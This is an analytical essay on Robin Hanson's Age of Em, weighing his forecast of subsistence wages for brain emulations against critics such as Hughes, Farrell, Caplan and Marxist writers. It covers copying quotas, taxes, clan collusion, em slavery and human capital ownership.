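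The usual reply to Marx, which Hanson also stresses, is that subsistence is much older than capitalism. There is good evidence of this for human societies. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Places with better land or more advanced technology had denser populations, but they found no significant effect on income per person. Better harvests had apparently increased population rather than income. Income figures for those dates are scarce and partly guesswork, which makes any effect harder to detect. Even so, the pattern held across societies with very different institutions, which is a problem for anyone who blames subsistence on markets alone.

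The medieval evidence doesn't fully answer Marx, because he never claimed that only capitalism kept people poor. Peasants also had children for many reasons besides profit, and their incomes fell because land was limited, whereas ems come from factories and file transfers, and the economy can keep making hardware for them. Medieval birth rates are therefore weak evidence of how many ems investors would make or what they would be willing to pay them.

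But Hanson could make his case without investors. Suppose a commune of 100 ems shares 1,000 computers equally, so that each has ten. If one member makes 100 copies of herself for company, there are 200 ems with five computers each. She and her copies now have 505 computers between them, up from ten, and everyone else has lost half of theirs. Nobody in the commune lends, hires or makes a profit, yet income per head has fallen, and equal sharing has rewarded the member who caused the fall. The commune can prevent this only with a rule about copying.

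Marx is therefore right that the outcome depends on social rules, but as Malthus's defenders point out, capitalist rules aren't the only ones that lead to it. Hughes recognized that abolishing the market in em labor wouldn't prevent it without limits on copying.

### The critics of longtermism

The best-known recent attacks from the left target longtermism rather than Hanson's emulation economy. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2023) argues that longtermism is inherently uncritical of existing economic institutions. Her main examples are books by the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. When they discuss climate change, she says, they consider only remedies that fit within present economic arrangements, such as clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions. She thinks this helps explain why longtermism attracts rich donors,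 since it lets them see themselves as saviors of the world without asking where their money came from.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, makes a similar point in an interview with Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*. Torres says that many people in the movement are neoliberals whose philosophy is "a kind of moral excuse" for continuing neoliberal policies. Torres adds that it gives billionaires a reason to treat space travel and merging minds with AI as more important than the 700 million people in extreme poverty.

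Neither Crary's essay nor the interview with Torres mentions Hanson, and their complaints apply to him only in part. He writes mainly about economic institutions, so he can't be accused of ignoring them. Thomas complains that transhumanists expect technology to change so much that present social conditions become irrelevant, but Hanson assumes that many of those conditions will persist. In *Fuller on Age of Em*, Hanson expects capital to keep taking a high share of income and its ownership to remain very unequal. His scenario doesn't flatter business either, since nearly all the workers are poor, although anyone who owns a share of the em economy does extremely well.

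Crary's criticism of moral arithmetic applies more directly. She argues that adding up welfare from a detached point of view hides just and unjust relationships between people. Consider two em worlds with the same number of ems, all equally happy. In one, the ems own the computers they run on, while in the other they rent them from the descendants of early investors. The utilitarian count Hanson uses in his evaluation chapter rates both worlds the same, but most people on the left, and plenty of others, would find something wrong with the second. Crary goes further and rejects the question of whether creating more happy people is a moral gain. That is harder to accept, because anyone deciding whether to permit a trillion ems would need some view on it.

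Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, argues that longtermists make the future so important that the past hardly matters. To resist this, he draws on the philosopher Walter Benjamin, who wanted historians to recover the people and struggles that stories of progress leave out. Unlike Kessler's longtermists, Hanson relies on the past constantly, but mostly for growth rates and typical habits. Kessler's argument suggests looking at what this omits, such as the strikes and laws that, along with rising wages, helped shorten the very long working weeks of the nineteenth century. Someone who remembered that history would be slower to assume that the em working day depends only on what is most productive.

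Some evidence also counts against applying capitalist realism to Silicon Valley as a whole. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan note that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg have all praised the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks. Banks was a socialist, and his Culture is a society without work or money, cared for by benevolent AIs. These men can evidently imagine the end of capitalism. Boucher and McAvan think the novels appeal to them because a future paradise can excuse social disruption and authoritarian politics now. Hanson offers no such paradise, so he is an odd representative of the ideology these critics describe.

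### An assumption in plain sight

Hanson's best defense against the charge that he presents a market order as natural is that he states his assumptions. During the mailing-list debate, Marcelo Rinesi remarked that the results depended on the absence of legal and social restrictions, and would change if the parameters did. Hanson agreed and said that this was how economic theorists worked. In *Disagreement Case Study*, he complains that Hughes instead attributed to him claims found "between the lines".

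The debate shows the value of this openness. Because Hanson had described a labor market, Hughes could propose a minimum wage for it, Hanson could estimate how far it would raise pay and how people would evade it, and they could agree on what enforcement would take. Kessler cites an estimate by MacAskill and Hilary Greaves that 10⁴⁵ people could live in the Milky Way. It would be hard to have the same argument about that estimate, because it leaves out who would own the planets and what anyone would earn.

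Fisher's work suggests why stating an assumption openly might not be enough. As Wark summarizes him, ideology doesn't need to fool anyone, because people can see through it and carry on as before. Readers can know that low regulation is an assumption and still come away thinking of it as the future, because Hanson spends hundreds of pages on that version and far fewer on the alternatives. He states the assumption early in the book, and readers could easily have forgotten it by the chapters on em marriage and religion.

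But this is a reason to develop the alternatives in more detail, which Hanson's critics could do as well as he could. In his closing remarks, Hughes accepted that Hanson had meant the essay mainly as analysis, then invited him to write about a more attractive future and the policies it would need. Hanson wanted more analysis of possible futures before anyone decided what to do about them. Neither went on in the debate to work out how an economy with Hughes's fifty-hour week and limits on copying would function.

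## Do subsistence wages follow from the technology or from the institutions?

Hanson and Hughes agreed that only a worldwide regulator could keep wages well above running costs. Hanson still called low wages a hard fact, while Hughes treated them as a choice. Copying ends the scarcity of skilled people, but it doesn't set wages by itself. Wages also depend on whether anybody manages to make labor scarce again, by law or by agreement among the ems.

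### What the low wage needs

Hanson's argument needs roughly these conditions:

| Condition | Technical or political? |
|---|---|
| A copied mind costs little more than the hardware it runs on | Technical |
| Anyone with spare hardware may copy a willing em | Political |
| Many capable suppliers compete for each job | Both: technology determines how many people engineers can scan, while law and trust determine whether clans can collude |
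| Lenders can collect debts from copies | Political |
| No minimum wage has much effect | Political, though technology affects how easily employers can evade it |
| Nobody can regulate the whole world | Political, though technology affects how well a regulator could see |

Of the conditions for subsistence wages, only cheap copying is purely technical. The political conditions differ in importance. In his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse loans to any upload whose family included a deliberate defaulter, or could lend to a whole family at once. He notes that the law would have to allow this. If it didn't, copying would be slower, but a family could still pay for new copies out of its members' earnings. Abolishing debt would therefore delay low wages more than prevent them. Permission to copy matters much more, because a single place that grants it might bring wages down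 everywhere.

In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson acknowledges that his book assumes "our social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many find lamentable". He thinks this breaks a taboo, because people usually discuss such failures only to scare others into preventing them. So he and his critics agree more than it seems about what the wage depends on. They disagree mainly about how likely it is that anyone could keep it above subsistence.

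### A quota and a tax, with invented numbers

To see how much the rules matter, suppose each em's yearly wage is 1,000 divided by the square root of the number of ems, so that quadrupling their number halves the wage. Running an em costs 10 a year.

| Rule | Number of ems | Wage | Surplus over hardware, per em | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Quota of 2,500 ems | 2,500 | 20 | 10 | 25,000 |
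| Tax of 5 per em | 4,444 | 15 | 5 | 22,222 |

The technology is the same in every row. With free copying, people keep adding ems until the wage falls to 10, at 10,000 ems. The quota stops them at 2,500, where the wage is still 20. The tax raises the cost of running an em to 15, so copying stops at 4,444 ems and the government collects 22,222.

Under the quota, who gets the extra 10 depends on who owns the ems' licenses to exist. If each em owns its license, it keeps the full 20 and can live on twice its hardware cost. If the government auctions the licenses to investors, the investors can charge each em 10 a year to use one, which brings it back to subsistence. Employers pay 20 either way. Anyone who wants to limit copying for the ems' sake therefore also has to care about who holds the licenses.

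Selection can also return if licenses are for sale. An em content to live on 12 can bid 8 for a license, while one who wants 15 can bid only 5, so the ems willing to live on the least will tend to buy the licenses.

The tax has a similar problem if the government shares the revenue equally among all ems. Each gets 5 back, which cancels out the tax and makes another copy worthwhile again, so the population grows to 10,000 and the wage falls to 10. The revenue can lift people above subsistence only if it goes to a group that copying can't enlarge, such as biological humans or ems who existed before a certain date.

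Both rules also make the economy smaller. If the wage equals what one more em would add to output, total output minus hardware costs is 100,000 with free copying, about 89,000 with the tax and 75,000 with the quota. The owners of the land, buildings and machines that ems work with lose the most. Their income falls from 100,000 to 50,000 under the quota, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against it.

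All this assumes that the quota applies everywhere. If only one city adopts it and buyers can get the same work from another, the other city will add ems until the wage is 10 again. The first city will have 2,500 ems and the second 7,500, so the quota will have changed only where ems live. This competition between cities is Hanson's best reason for treating the low wage almost as a consequence of the technology.

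### What Hanson says about limits, minimum wages and clans

In his chapter summaries, Hanson accepts that global limits on copying could prevent low wages, but he thinks the surveillance they require would be hard to manage. Even imperfect surveillance could keep wages above subsistence, though. Suppose that under the quota, fines and confiscation cost anyone who runs a hidden em an average of 4 a year. Hiding ems is then profitable only until the wage falls to 14, with about 5,100 ems running. Weak enforcement therefore gives a wage between 10 and 20. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson used a minimum wage of a hundred times the hardware cost, which makes cheating extremely tempting. He doubted that regulators could raise wages more than tenfold, but even a doubling would matter a lot to an em who otherwise has nothing to spare.

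Ems might also be easier to inspect than humans. According to the abstract of the book's chapter *Rules*, wider surveillance makes it easier for ems to notice violations and identify the guilty. In his summaries, Hanson also describes a "safe", a sealed computer in which copies of two ems can discuss a secret. Only a single yes or no comes out, so one em can convince another without revealing anything else. Rival cities could presumably use safes to check each other's hardware for unlicensed ems. If so, getting every city to accept the inspections would be harder than detecting violations.

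Hanson told io9 that minimum wage laws could force wages up but would put the places that passed them at a disadvantage. He expects many places to regulate many things eventually, but he thinks competition would favor rules that help a place compete, such as intellectual property laws that encourage innovation. If most human governments were cautious about the first ems, the em economy would grow in the few places that welcomed them, and those places would soon dominate the world.

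Many rich countries have kept minimum wages for decades while trading with countries that pay far less, so competition between jurisdictions does not always eliminate wage floors. But workers in rich countries are hard to replace, partly because few people can move and partly because skills and institutions differ between countries. An em city that allowed lower wages could run copies of the same workers, so competition between jurisdictions should be stronger for ems than it has been for humans.

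How quickly a permissive city would win depends on whether one measures in human or em time. If the economy doubles every month, a typical em experiences about 83 years between doublings. Other em cities would therefore have decades of subjective time to notice a rival pulling ahead and imitate, boycott or threaten it. If a human legislature spent four months on a bill, the em economy would be 16 times larger when it finished. On Hanson's figures, then, joint limits look hardest to arrange at the very beginning, while humans still make the rules.

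Clans could also restrict copying without any law. Hanson expects them to negotiate wages and to discourage their members from competing with one another. In a discussion on Overcoming Bias, one commenter doubted that contracts within clans could stop copies from undercutting each other, arguing that plenty of ems would work for less if the alternative was death and that contracts don't enforce themselves. Hanson's 1994 suggestion that a family could centralize its decisions about copying partly answers this objection, because the family could decline to make copies that would undercut existing members.

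A clan can keep wages up by limiting its own copies, but this works less well when clans compete. In the illustration, a single clan that controlled all copying would run 2,500 ems at a wage of 20, the same as under the quota, because that number maximizes its income after hardware costs. If two clans each choose how many copies to run, taking the other's number as given, the wage falls to 13.3. With ten clans, it falls to 10.5. Clans could therefore keep pay up in a trade that very few of them had mastered, but not in ordinary jobs open to many of the thousand or so leading clans.

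### Taxing uploads and paying humans

In 1994 Hanson advised politicians to tax uploads and their copies rather than ban them, if voters forced them to do something. He argued that a ban in one country would only delay uploads until another country went ahead, and that even under a world government some people might copy themselves in secret. The tax could compensate those who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than without the tax, but still faster than without uploads. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise, because groups that a society sets apart are more likely to rebel.

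A footnote adds that such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if each copy is counted separately. The ems do hand over the money, but in the illustration those who exist still have 10 left after the tax, the same as without it, because there are fewer of them and employers pay more. The burden falls on the owners of land and machines, whose income drops by a third, and on the 5,556 ems who are never made, though Hanson and Hughes disagreed about whether those missing ems have lost anything. A human who owns nothing gains from the tax, while one who lives on rents may lose more than the tax pays back.

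In his Overcoming Bias post *Em Redistribution*, a preview of the book's section on the subject, Hanson expects little redistribution. He argues that people today worry mostly about inequality in average income between families in the same nation at the same time. He says that financial inequality between siblings in the United States is three times as great, yet governments mostly leave it to parents.

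The nearest equivalent for ems is the difference in average income between clans in the same city, which would be small because nearly all ems earn close to subsistence. Clans would differ much more in size, but governments almost never take from families with many descendants to give to families with few.

If em cities redistributed money by individual income, the results would seem odd. Humans would pay ems, because typical ems have less money than the poorest humans. A city might adjust for humans' higher living costs, but it might then press humans who needed help to become ems, who are cheaper to support. Money would also go from the few wealthy copies of ordinary people to the many poor copies of the most successful people.

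Hanson thinks em cities that often fight large, expensive wars might redistribute more, though he says the historical evidence only "weakly suggests" this. Over the past two centuries, the big increases in top tax rates mostly followed wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served. The top American rate, for example, rose from 15 to 67 percent in 1917.

These precedents are reasonable evidence about taxes, but they can't support the prediction of low wages. Hanson expects little redistribution partly because em incomes are so equal, and that equality results from his having already assumed that nobody limits copying. He discusses laws restricting copying and stronger global governance as variations on his scenario, but only briefly, near the end of the book.

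### Farrell on efficiency and hierarchy

Henry Farrell, a political scientist at George Washington University, enjoyed the book but doubts that competition would produce the institutions Hanson expects. In the Washington Monthly, he objects that Hanson applies evolutionary theory to societies and assumes they will quickly converge on globally efficient solutions. To the limited extent that firms in real markets come to resemble one another, Farrell thinks this owes at least as much to politics and to people's preference for others like themselves as to anyone finding the best way to run a firm. Evolution may produce new arrangements, but "haltingly, and in unexpected ways". Following the social theorist Ernest Gellner, he thinks social science can identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures, but can't predict which one will happen.

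Farrell also objects that Hanson gives markets priority and either subordinates hierarchy to them or pushes it aside. He contrasts this with the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which copied minds are everywhere and the techniques for making them also serve to reshape and break them. The result is a solar system full of vast hierarchies of exploitation. Farrell finds this stranger and more complex picture closer to what he expects. (He also found the book unclear on whether ems are free, a question about ownership more than wages.)

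In *Henry Farrell on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that he is predicting social climate rather than social weather. People can't forecast the weather months ahead, but they can work out how a lasting change, such as more carbon in the air, will shift the distribution of weather. He asks whether Farrell believes that societies are as likely to move away from efficient practices as toward them. He also points out that expecting more hierarchy and fewer markets is itself a claim about the distribution of futures. He suspects that Farrell overestimated his confidence in his prediction, which he offers with wide uncertainty.

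Hanson is right that a tendency toward efficiency is enough for such a forecast, and Farrell doesn't deny that the tendency exists. But the comparison with climate also supports Hanson's critics. Climate scientists usually project several paths for emissions because the outcome depends on what governments do. Rules about copying affect em wages at least as much as government policy affects emissions, yet Hanson works out only one path in detail.

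Farrell's point about slow convergence weakens the wage forecast less than he might expect. Low wages require only one place that allows copying, sells its work to everyone else and survives, even if most of the world does not adopt efficient institutions. It does much more to weaken Hanson's predictions about how ems will vote, go to court or plan their cities, because those depend on many societies finding similar solutions.

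His point about hierarchy matters more for wages, because a powerful state or alliance might shut the permissive city down. A state strong enough to prevent free copying could use that power to protect the ems' pay, as Hughes hoped, or to run the ems itself and keep the surplus, much as in Rajaniemi's novels. In both cases, wages would depend on who held power and not on the cost of another copy.

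### A forecast or a manifesto?

In his *Book Review*, Alexander calls the book "a manifesto", among other things. Hanson often assumes that a more competitive future will converge on optimal institutions. Alexander considers this dangerous in a forecast, but excellent for explaining one's favorite institutions to thousands of people who think they are reading fun science fiction. He compares Hanson to John Watkins, whom Hanson cites as a forecaster who did well. Watkins predicted in 1900 that English would drop the letters C, X and Q within a century, presumably because they were inefficient.

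Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also suspects that Hanson has "embedded his hopes for a better world into his vision of ems". In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, his review of the book for the journal *Futures*, Baum (2017) singles out the passages on prediction markets and on combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on whole combinations of goods. He thinks these passages contain little about ems and seem mainly to promote the two schemes for use today. He also thinks the book does too little to support its recommendation to hasten the em era. Even so, he praises it as by far the most detailed account of an em world and a good baseline for further study.

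In *Baum on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that futurists habitually imagine better machines but assume that social arrangements won't improve. He thinks we should expect both to improve, especially in a very competitive world. This is a fair reply, and his liking an institution doesn't make it less likely to spread.

But if ems get better at designing institutions, they might also get better at reaching and keeping agreements. Hanson expects them to have decision markets that forecast the results of a policy, and safes that let rivals verify claims without giving away secrets. Both would help cities negotiate a limit on copying. He can answer that a better auction helps the first city that adopts it, while a limit on copying hurts any city that adopts it alone. That makes the limit harder to achieve, but a society so much better at other kinds of cooperation might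 still achieve it.

The economist Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, suggests reading the book differently in Marginal Revolution's *The Age of Em, by Robin Hanson* (2016). He calls it "Straussian" commentary on the present, after the philosopher Leo Strauss, who looked for hidden meanings in old texts. On this reading, Hanson is often describing our own world with a few parameters changed to bring out a moral point. Cowen also calls the book a satire on the rest of social science and a theodicy, an attempt to reconcile God with the existence of evil. The evil here would come from competition in a world where people can copy things. Farrell reports that Cowen doesn't expect the predicted future to happen.

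On this reading, the book's argument doesn't depend on its political forecast coming true. Cowen's most useful remark for the question of wages is that the book shows how much of the world we know depends on "fixed factors", inputs that nobody can quickly make more of. Skilled people are the most important of these today. Copying would remove the limit on their supply, and a legal quota on copies would restore it.

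### How often rivals keep costly agreements

The dispute now depends largely on how often rivals have kept to joint limits that went against their own interests, a question historians could help answer. The record is mixed. In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and the limits largely held until Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then ran a large secret program for most of two decades. Members of the oil cartel OPEC have often exceeded their production quotas.

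The 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer has done much better. When emissions of one banned chemical rose in the 2010s, scientists detected the increase in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But affordable substitutes existed for most uses, so complying cost fairly little, while giving up a workforce that anyone could copy at will would cost much more.

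A useful count would concentrate on agreements where cheating was profitable, was easy to hide, and could ruin the arrangement even if only one party did it. Unlicensed copying of ems seems to be profitable, and one party seems able to ruin the arrangement by doing it, but copying on that scale may be harder to hide. One hidden em would be almost impossible to find, but it would hardly affect wages. To push the wage in the illustration from 20 back to 10, cheats would have to run three hidden ems for every licensed one, and the power and cooling for all that hardware could expose them. The very efficient computers that Hanson expects would make the hardware easier to conceal.

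Even with a good count, we would not know how long the agreement had to last. Hanson's em era lasts a year or two in calendar time, and human rivals have often kept agreements for longer than that. If ems had to keep the agreement themselves, they would have to keep it through a thousand years or more of their own politics, as they experience time.

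## Ownership: are the emulations free workers, slaves or capital, and who lives off them?

An em on a subsistence wage could be a free worker, a debtor or somebody's property, and Farrell, in his Washington Monthly review, could not tell which of these Hanson expects. He finds that in some passages, ems can work out that they are enslaved and refuse to cooperate, so owners end up with something like a free labor market. In others, Hanson seems to think his predictions hold whether or not ems are slaves.

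In Rajaniemi's novels, which Farrell finds closer to the future he expects, the copied minds are called "gogols". The name presumably refers to Nikolai Gogol, whose *Dead Souls* follows a swindler who buys legal title to dead serfs. Bosses in Rajaniemi's novels can reshape or break their workers, which leaves the workers little to bargain with.

Hanson answers on Overcoming Bias that Rajaniemi likes *The Age of Em* and wrote a blurb for it, so he probably doesn't see the two futures as opposites. Hanson also says that much of the book doesn't depend on whether ems are slaves, though some of it does, such as the discussion of how ems might detect that someone has secretly enslaved them. This claim is fair for the hot cities, fast minds and low wages, but much less so for ems' votes, marriages and right to suicide. Hanson's case for calling this a good future also depends heavily on ems being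 able to refuse.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson says he never claimed ems would not be slaves, only that there is no good reason to expect most of them to be. He points out that most people in history were not slaves, even when competition was strong, and argues that low wages leave little profit in owning anyone.

### What an owner gains when wages are low

The profit argument comes from the history of serfdom. Hanson's *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who wrote in 2006 that there is no point in enslaving a man unless a free man's wage is well above the cost of feeding, housing and clothing him. By 1300, Europe was so crowded that wages were close to that cost, and serfdom had withered away. Russian serfdom arose mainly in the sixteenth century, after gunpowder had opened the steppe to settlement. Land was plentiful and workers were scarce, so landowners tied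 peasants to the land to avoid bidding up their wages.

Hanson applies this to ems. If an em costs $10 a year to run and the market wage is $100, anyone who secretly copies an em and forces it to work saves $90 a year. If the wage falls to $11, the saving is only $1, and the owner still has to guard the slave. Hanson concludes that minimum wages and limits on copying, which people propose to protect ems, would make enslaving them more tempting. He thinks letting wages fall would protect ems more reliably than trying to inspect every object that might contain a computer.

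This comparison assumes that a slave produces as much as a free worker. Without that assumption, an owner's yearly advantage over an employer who hires is

(w − h) + (s − f) − g

where w is the free wage, h is the cost of running an em, s and f are the values of what a slave and a free worker produce, and g is the cost of guarding and punishing. Low wages shrink only the first bracket. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 10, w and f are both 11, and g is 0.5:

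| What force does to output | Owner's advantage per em |
|---|---|
| No effect | 0.5 |
| Raises it by a fifth | 2.7 |
| Lowers it by a tenth | −0.6 |

So when wages are near subsistence, the profit in slavery depends mostly on whether force gets more work out of the same hardware. Even a gain of 0.5 per em could add up, since one owner could have a billion ems. If wages were 50 percent above subsistence, one of the figures Bayesian Investor considered, the first bracket would be 5 and slavery would be much more profitable.

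Highly trained ems are in more danger, because their wages must also repay the cost of training them. In the earlier example, where career pay was 1,100 and hardware cost 100, a thief who stole one copy would pay nothing for its training and would save 1,000 on every copy he ran. Hanson warned in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". He suggested that cautious uploads might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct.

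History also suggests that low wages aren't enough to prevent slavery. Hanson says nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until about two centuries ago, yet he estimates that a tenth of the people in the Roman Empire were slaves. Armies captured many of them, so nobody had to decide whether raising them was worth the cost. Hanson told io9 that supply and demand set a price but don't determine who owns what. If ems begin as property, low profits give their owners little reason to buy more, but also little reason to free the ones they have.

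### Docility and pain

Caplan expects a large majority of ems to be "effectively slaves", with little human personality. Caplan (2016) argues that people feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human, so neither they nor their legal systems would protect ems. The humans in charge at the start would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. Without legal or moral barriers, they would choose whatever paid best.

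In a later post, Caplan (2016) says he thinks docile slaves would be more profitable, because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them. Slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them submit, but an em's owner could copy someone who was already docile.

Caplan also expects owners to use pain. Physical punishment is rare at work today, and Hanson infers in his book that pain doesn't motivate skilled workers well. In his Econlib review, Caplan replies that employers avoid physical punishment because free workers would quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, feared execution if they failed, and produced a bomb quickly. The example is less clear than Caplan suggests, because Stalin also rewarded the leading scientists with prizes, cars and country houses.

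Caplan's best argument, made in a rejoinder to Hanson, is about information. He explains that slave owners often offered rewards as well as threats because they didn't know what each slave could do. They had to guess at quotas, and an owner who guessed too high would punish people who had done their best. An owner who threatened to kill everyone below the ninetieth percentile would have to kill nine slaves in ten. With ems, an owner could run a few dozen copies of one worker under threat of death, see what they achieved, and demand as much from every other copy.

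This would work best for jobs that stay the same for a long time. Peter McCluskey, commenting under Caplan's first post, calculates that a human who checked on typical ems once a day would leave them alone for three or four of their years. He compares them to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, a setting where slavery did not work well. Owners could use fast em overseers instead, but McCluskey expects em managers to treat other ems with empathy, as human managers treat humans.

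Hanson's main reply, that threats work badly for creative jobs, is convincing but limited. He also reports in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he searched for research on what makes workers productive and never came across a claim that "robot-like" workers or tortured slaves were the most productive in modern jobs. Caplan objects that this research covers people who are free to quit. This is a good objection to using the research as evidence about pain, but a weaker one about docility, since modern employers already have good reason to hire docile people if they work better. Hanson found that psychologists link docility to agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly to neuroticism, which hurts.

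The two also disagree about how ems would start out. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or murder victims. This makes immediate mass slavery less likely, but a volunteer's expectations don't bind whoever holds a copy later. Hanson concedes elsewhere that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive enslaved em could make up a whole sector of slaves.

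Caplan considers his own scenario a great outcome, because he doubts ems would be conscious and thinks they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. For anyone who thinks ems would be conscious, it is one of the worst futures discussed in this debate.

### What the history of slavery supports

Caplan told Hanson to read the literature on slavery, so he did. Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, and describes four ways of dividing them:

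- **full control:** the owner directs the work closely and often threatens pain, as in mines, galleys and cotton fields
- **mixed control:** the slave decides many details of the work, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some income or status
- **debt:** the worker owes a loan but is mostly free to choose a job and a home
- **ransom:** the slave, or the slave's associates, buy the rights back

Hanson expects full control to be efficient for some em jobs, but not for most, because most will be complex. For complex jobs, he thinks debt "should be good enough" and outright slavery would only hurt motivation. He adds that a poor em has an alternative to slavery that poor humans lacked, since it can run more slowly and remain free.

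Research on older forms of slavery supports part of this. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that owners relied on pain for work that mainly needed effort and offered rewards for work that mainly needed care. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, for instance, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pickmen at the seam were all free. Full control should therefore be most tempting in dull jobs with easily measured output, which are also the jobs where Caplan's method of testing copies would work. Hanson expects automation to take over many of those jobs, so how common such control became would depend heavily on how many were left for ems.

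The economic historian Bradley Hansen thinks Hanson read too quickly. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, disputes four of his statements:

| Hanson's statement | Hansen's objection |
|---|---|
| Slaves were about 10 percent of the population of the US South | They were 25 percent in Tennessee and 57 percent in South Carolina |
| White men fathered only 1 to 2 percent of slave babies | Nobody knows; in interviews by African American interviewers, as many as 10 percent of former slaves said their father was white |
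| Indentured servants sold themselves into slavery for a limited time | He knows of no historian who treats the two as equivalent |
| Failures in credit markets may explain why owners didn't turn slaves into debtors | Well-developed credit markets helped people buy slaves |

The first correction matters most for ems. Slaves were about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860, not a tenth. Slavery was a central part of the economy where the law protected it and a profitable crop suited it.

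Credit also matters because loans pay for much of the copying in Hanson's scenario. He lists better credit markets among the things that discourage slavery today, but in the American South credit helped slavery expand, because planters could borrow to buy slaves, who could seldom borrow to buy their own freedom. Hanson also notes that most slavery today is debt bondage, and he says that the harder it is for someone to change jobs, the more that person resembles a slave. By that standard, an em in debt to the owner of the only computer it can run on would be very close to a slave, whatever the terms of its contract.

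### Labor power or machinery?

Marxists have a further reason to care whether an em is a worker or a possession. Marx held that workers sell their labor power, the capacity to work, for a limited time. Their work creates new value, and the employer keeps whatever exceeds their wages, which Marx called surplus value. In his theory, a machine creates no value and only passes on its own cost to the product as it wears out. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* (Liu, 2025) explains that on this theory capital as a whole depends on wage labor, even with very advanced technology.

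An em can be classed as either a worker or machinery. Suppose a free em's work adds 12 to the value of a product, and its wage of 10 just pays for its hardware. Marx would count the remaining 2 as surplus value. Now suppose a neighboring firm owns an identical em that does the same work on the same hardware. If that em counts as machinery, it adds only the 10 it cost, and any profit must come from workers elsewhere. If every firm bought its ems instead of hiring them, surplus value would disappear from the economy even though the ems' work had not changed.

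A Marxist can reply that value depends on relations between people, not on the physical details of the work, so ownership should matter. But in *Capital*, Marx describes cotton planters extracting surplus labor from slaves, sometimes using up a life in seven years, so he did not simply put slaves in the same category as looms. An owned em might then create value if it counts as an enslaved person but not if it counts as software, and Marx had no need for a test to tell the two apart.

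Liu cites *Inhuman Power* for the possibility that AI could make humanity redundant. Using Marx's reasoning, however, Liu thinks mass technological unemployment is unlikely under capitalism, because displaced people become so cheap to hire that firms have less reason to buy robots. That reasoning fails if a machine costs less to run than a human needs to live on, as an em does.

The growth paper avoids the puzzle because it has no separate theory of value. Hanson gets the same wages whether machines repay loans or investors own them outright. This approach is simpler and makes clearer predictions about pay. But because the model treats loans and ownership as interchangeable, it doesn't show what happens when an em wants to stop work. A free em can default on its loan, while a slave's owner can copy it again or erase it.

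### Humans who live on capital

Humans could live off ems without owning any. In the earlier illustration with free copying, the owners of land, buildings and machines receive as much as all the ems together, even if every em is free and has no debts.

Human owners could become very rich. In the main case of Hanson's growth model, income per human doubles about every 19 months if humans as a group keep a constant share of total income, even while output per worker falls. Caplan therefore objects to calling these humans marginalized. In his Econlib review, he says nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, and he later compares the humans to General Motors shareholders who don't personally assemble cars. Hanson, commenting under the review, asks how much control stockholders have over public firms. They would have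 even less over firms run by ems, because the managers would live through a thousand subjective years between one annual report and the next.

The comparison also leaves out people with no shares. The poorest half of the world's adults own about 2 percent of its wealth, and for most of them the ability to work is by far their most valuable asset. In 1994, Hanson suggested letting people trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to trade early, because a buyer who expected ems soon would pay little for future human wages. Hanson told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans", and that ems might mainly offer them the chance to become ems.

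In his debate with Hanson, Hughes said that owning mutual funds didn't reassure him, because he felt that unaccountable elites controlled his political institutions. He wanted a basic income, but added that giving everyone in the world mutual fund shares would improve the scenario. If Hanson is right about growth, this would be cheap. A fund that kept pace with an economy doubling every month would turn $100 into about $400,000 in a year, so $100 for every person alive, or roughly $800 billion in total, might be enough to make everyone comfortable. But somebody would have to arrange it before the boom, and people would have to keep their shares. Hanson replied that his scenario was consistent with either high or low concentration of ownership, so the forecast doesn't settle whether most humans would be rich.

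The sociologist Steve Fuller objects to the humans' position even if they are comfortable. In a 2017 review for the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, he called Hanson's picture of humans living as if in wildlife sanctuaries "trans-species paternalism". Unlike animals in a sanctuary, Hanson's humans hold legal title to much of the economy, but ems would run nearly all of the institutions that make the title worth having. If humans keep their property only as long as ems choose to respect it, they depend on ems more than the word "owner" suggests.

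### A small risk in every generation

Hanson gives a reason ems might respect human property. People today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would threaten legal and financial systems everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to retirees. Ems retire too, so he calls it a "reasonable hope" that they would leave human property alone if both groups used the same institutions. He made a similar point in 1994, arguing that short people don't revolt and kill all the tall people because they would have to wonder which group would be next.

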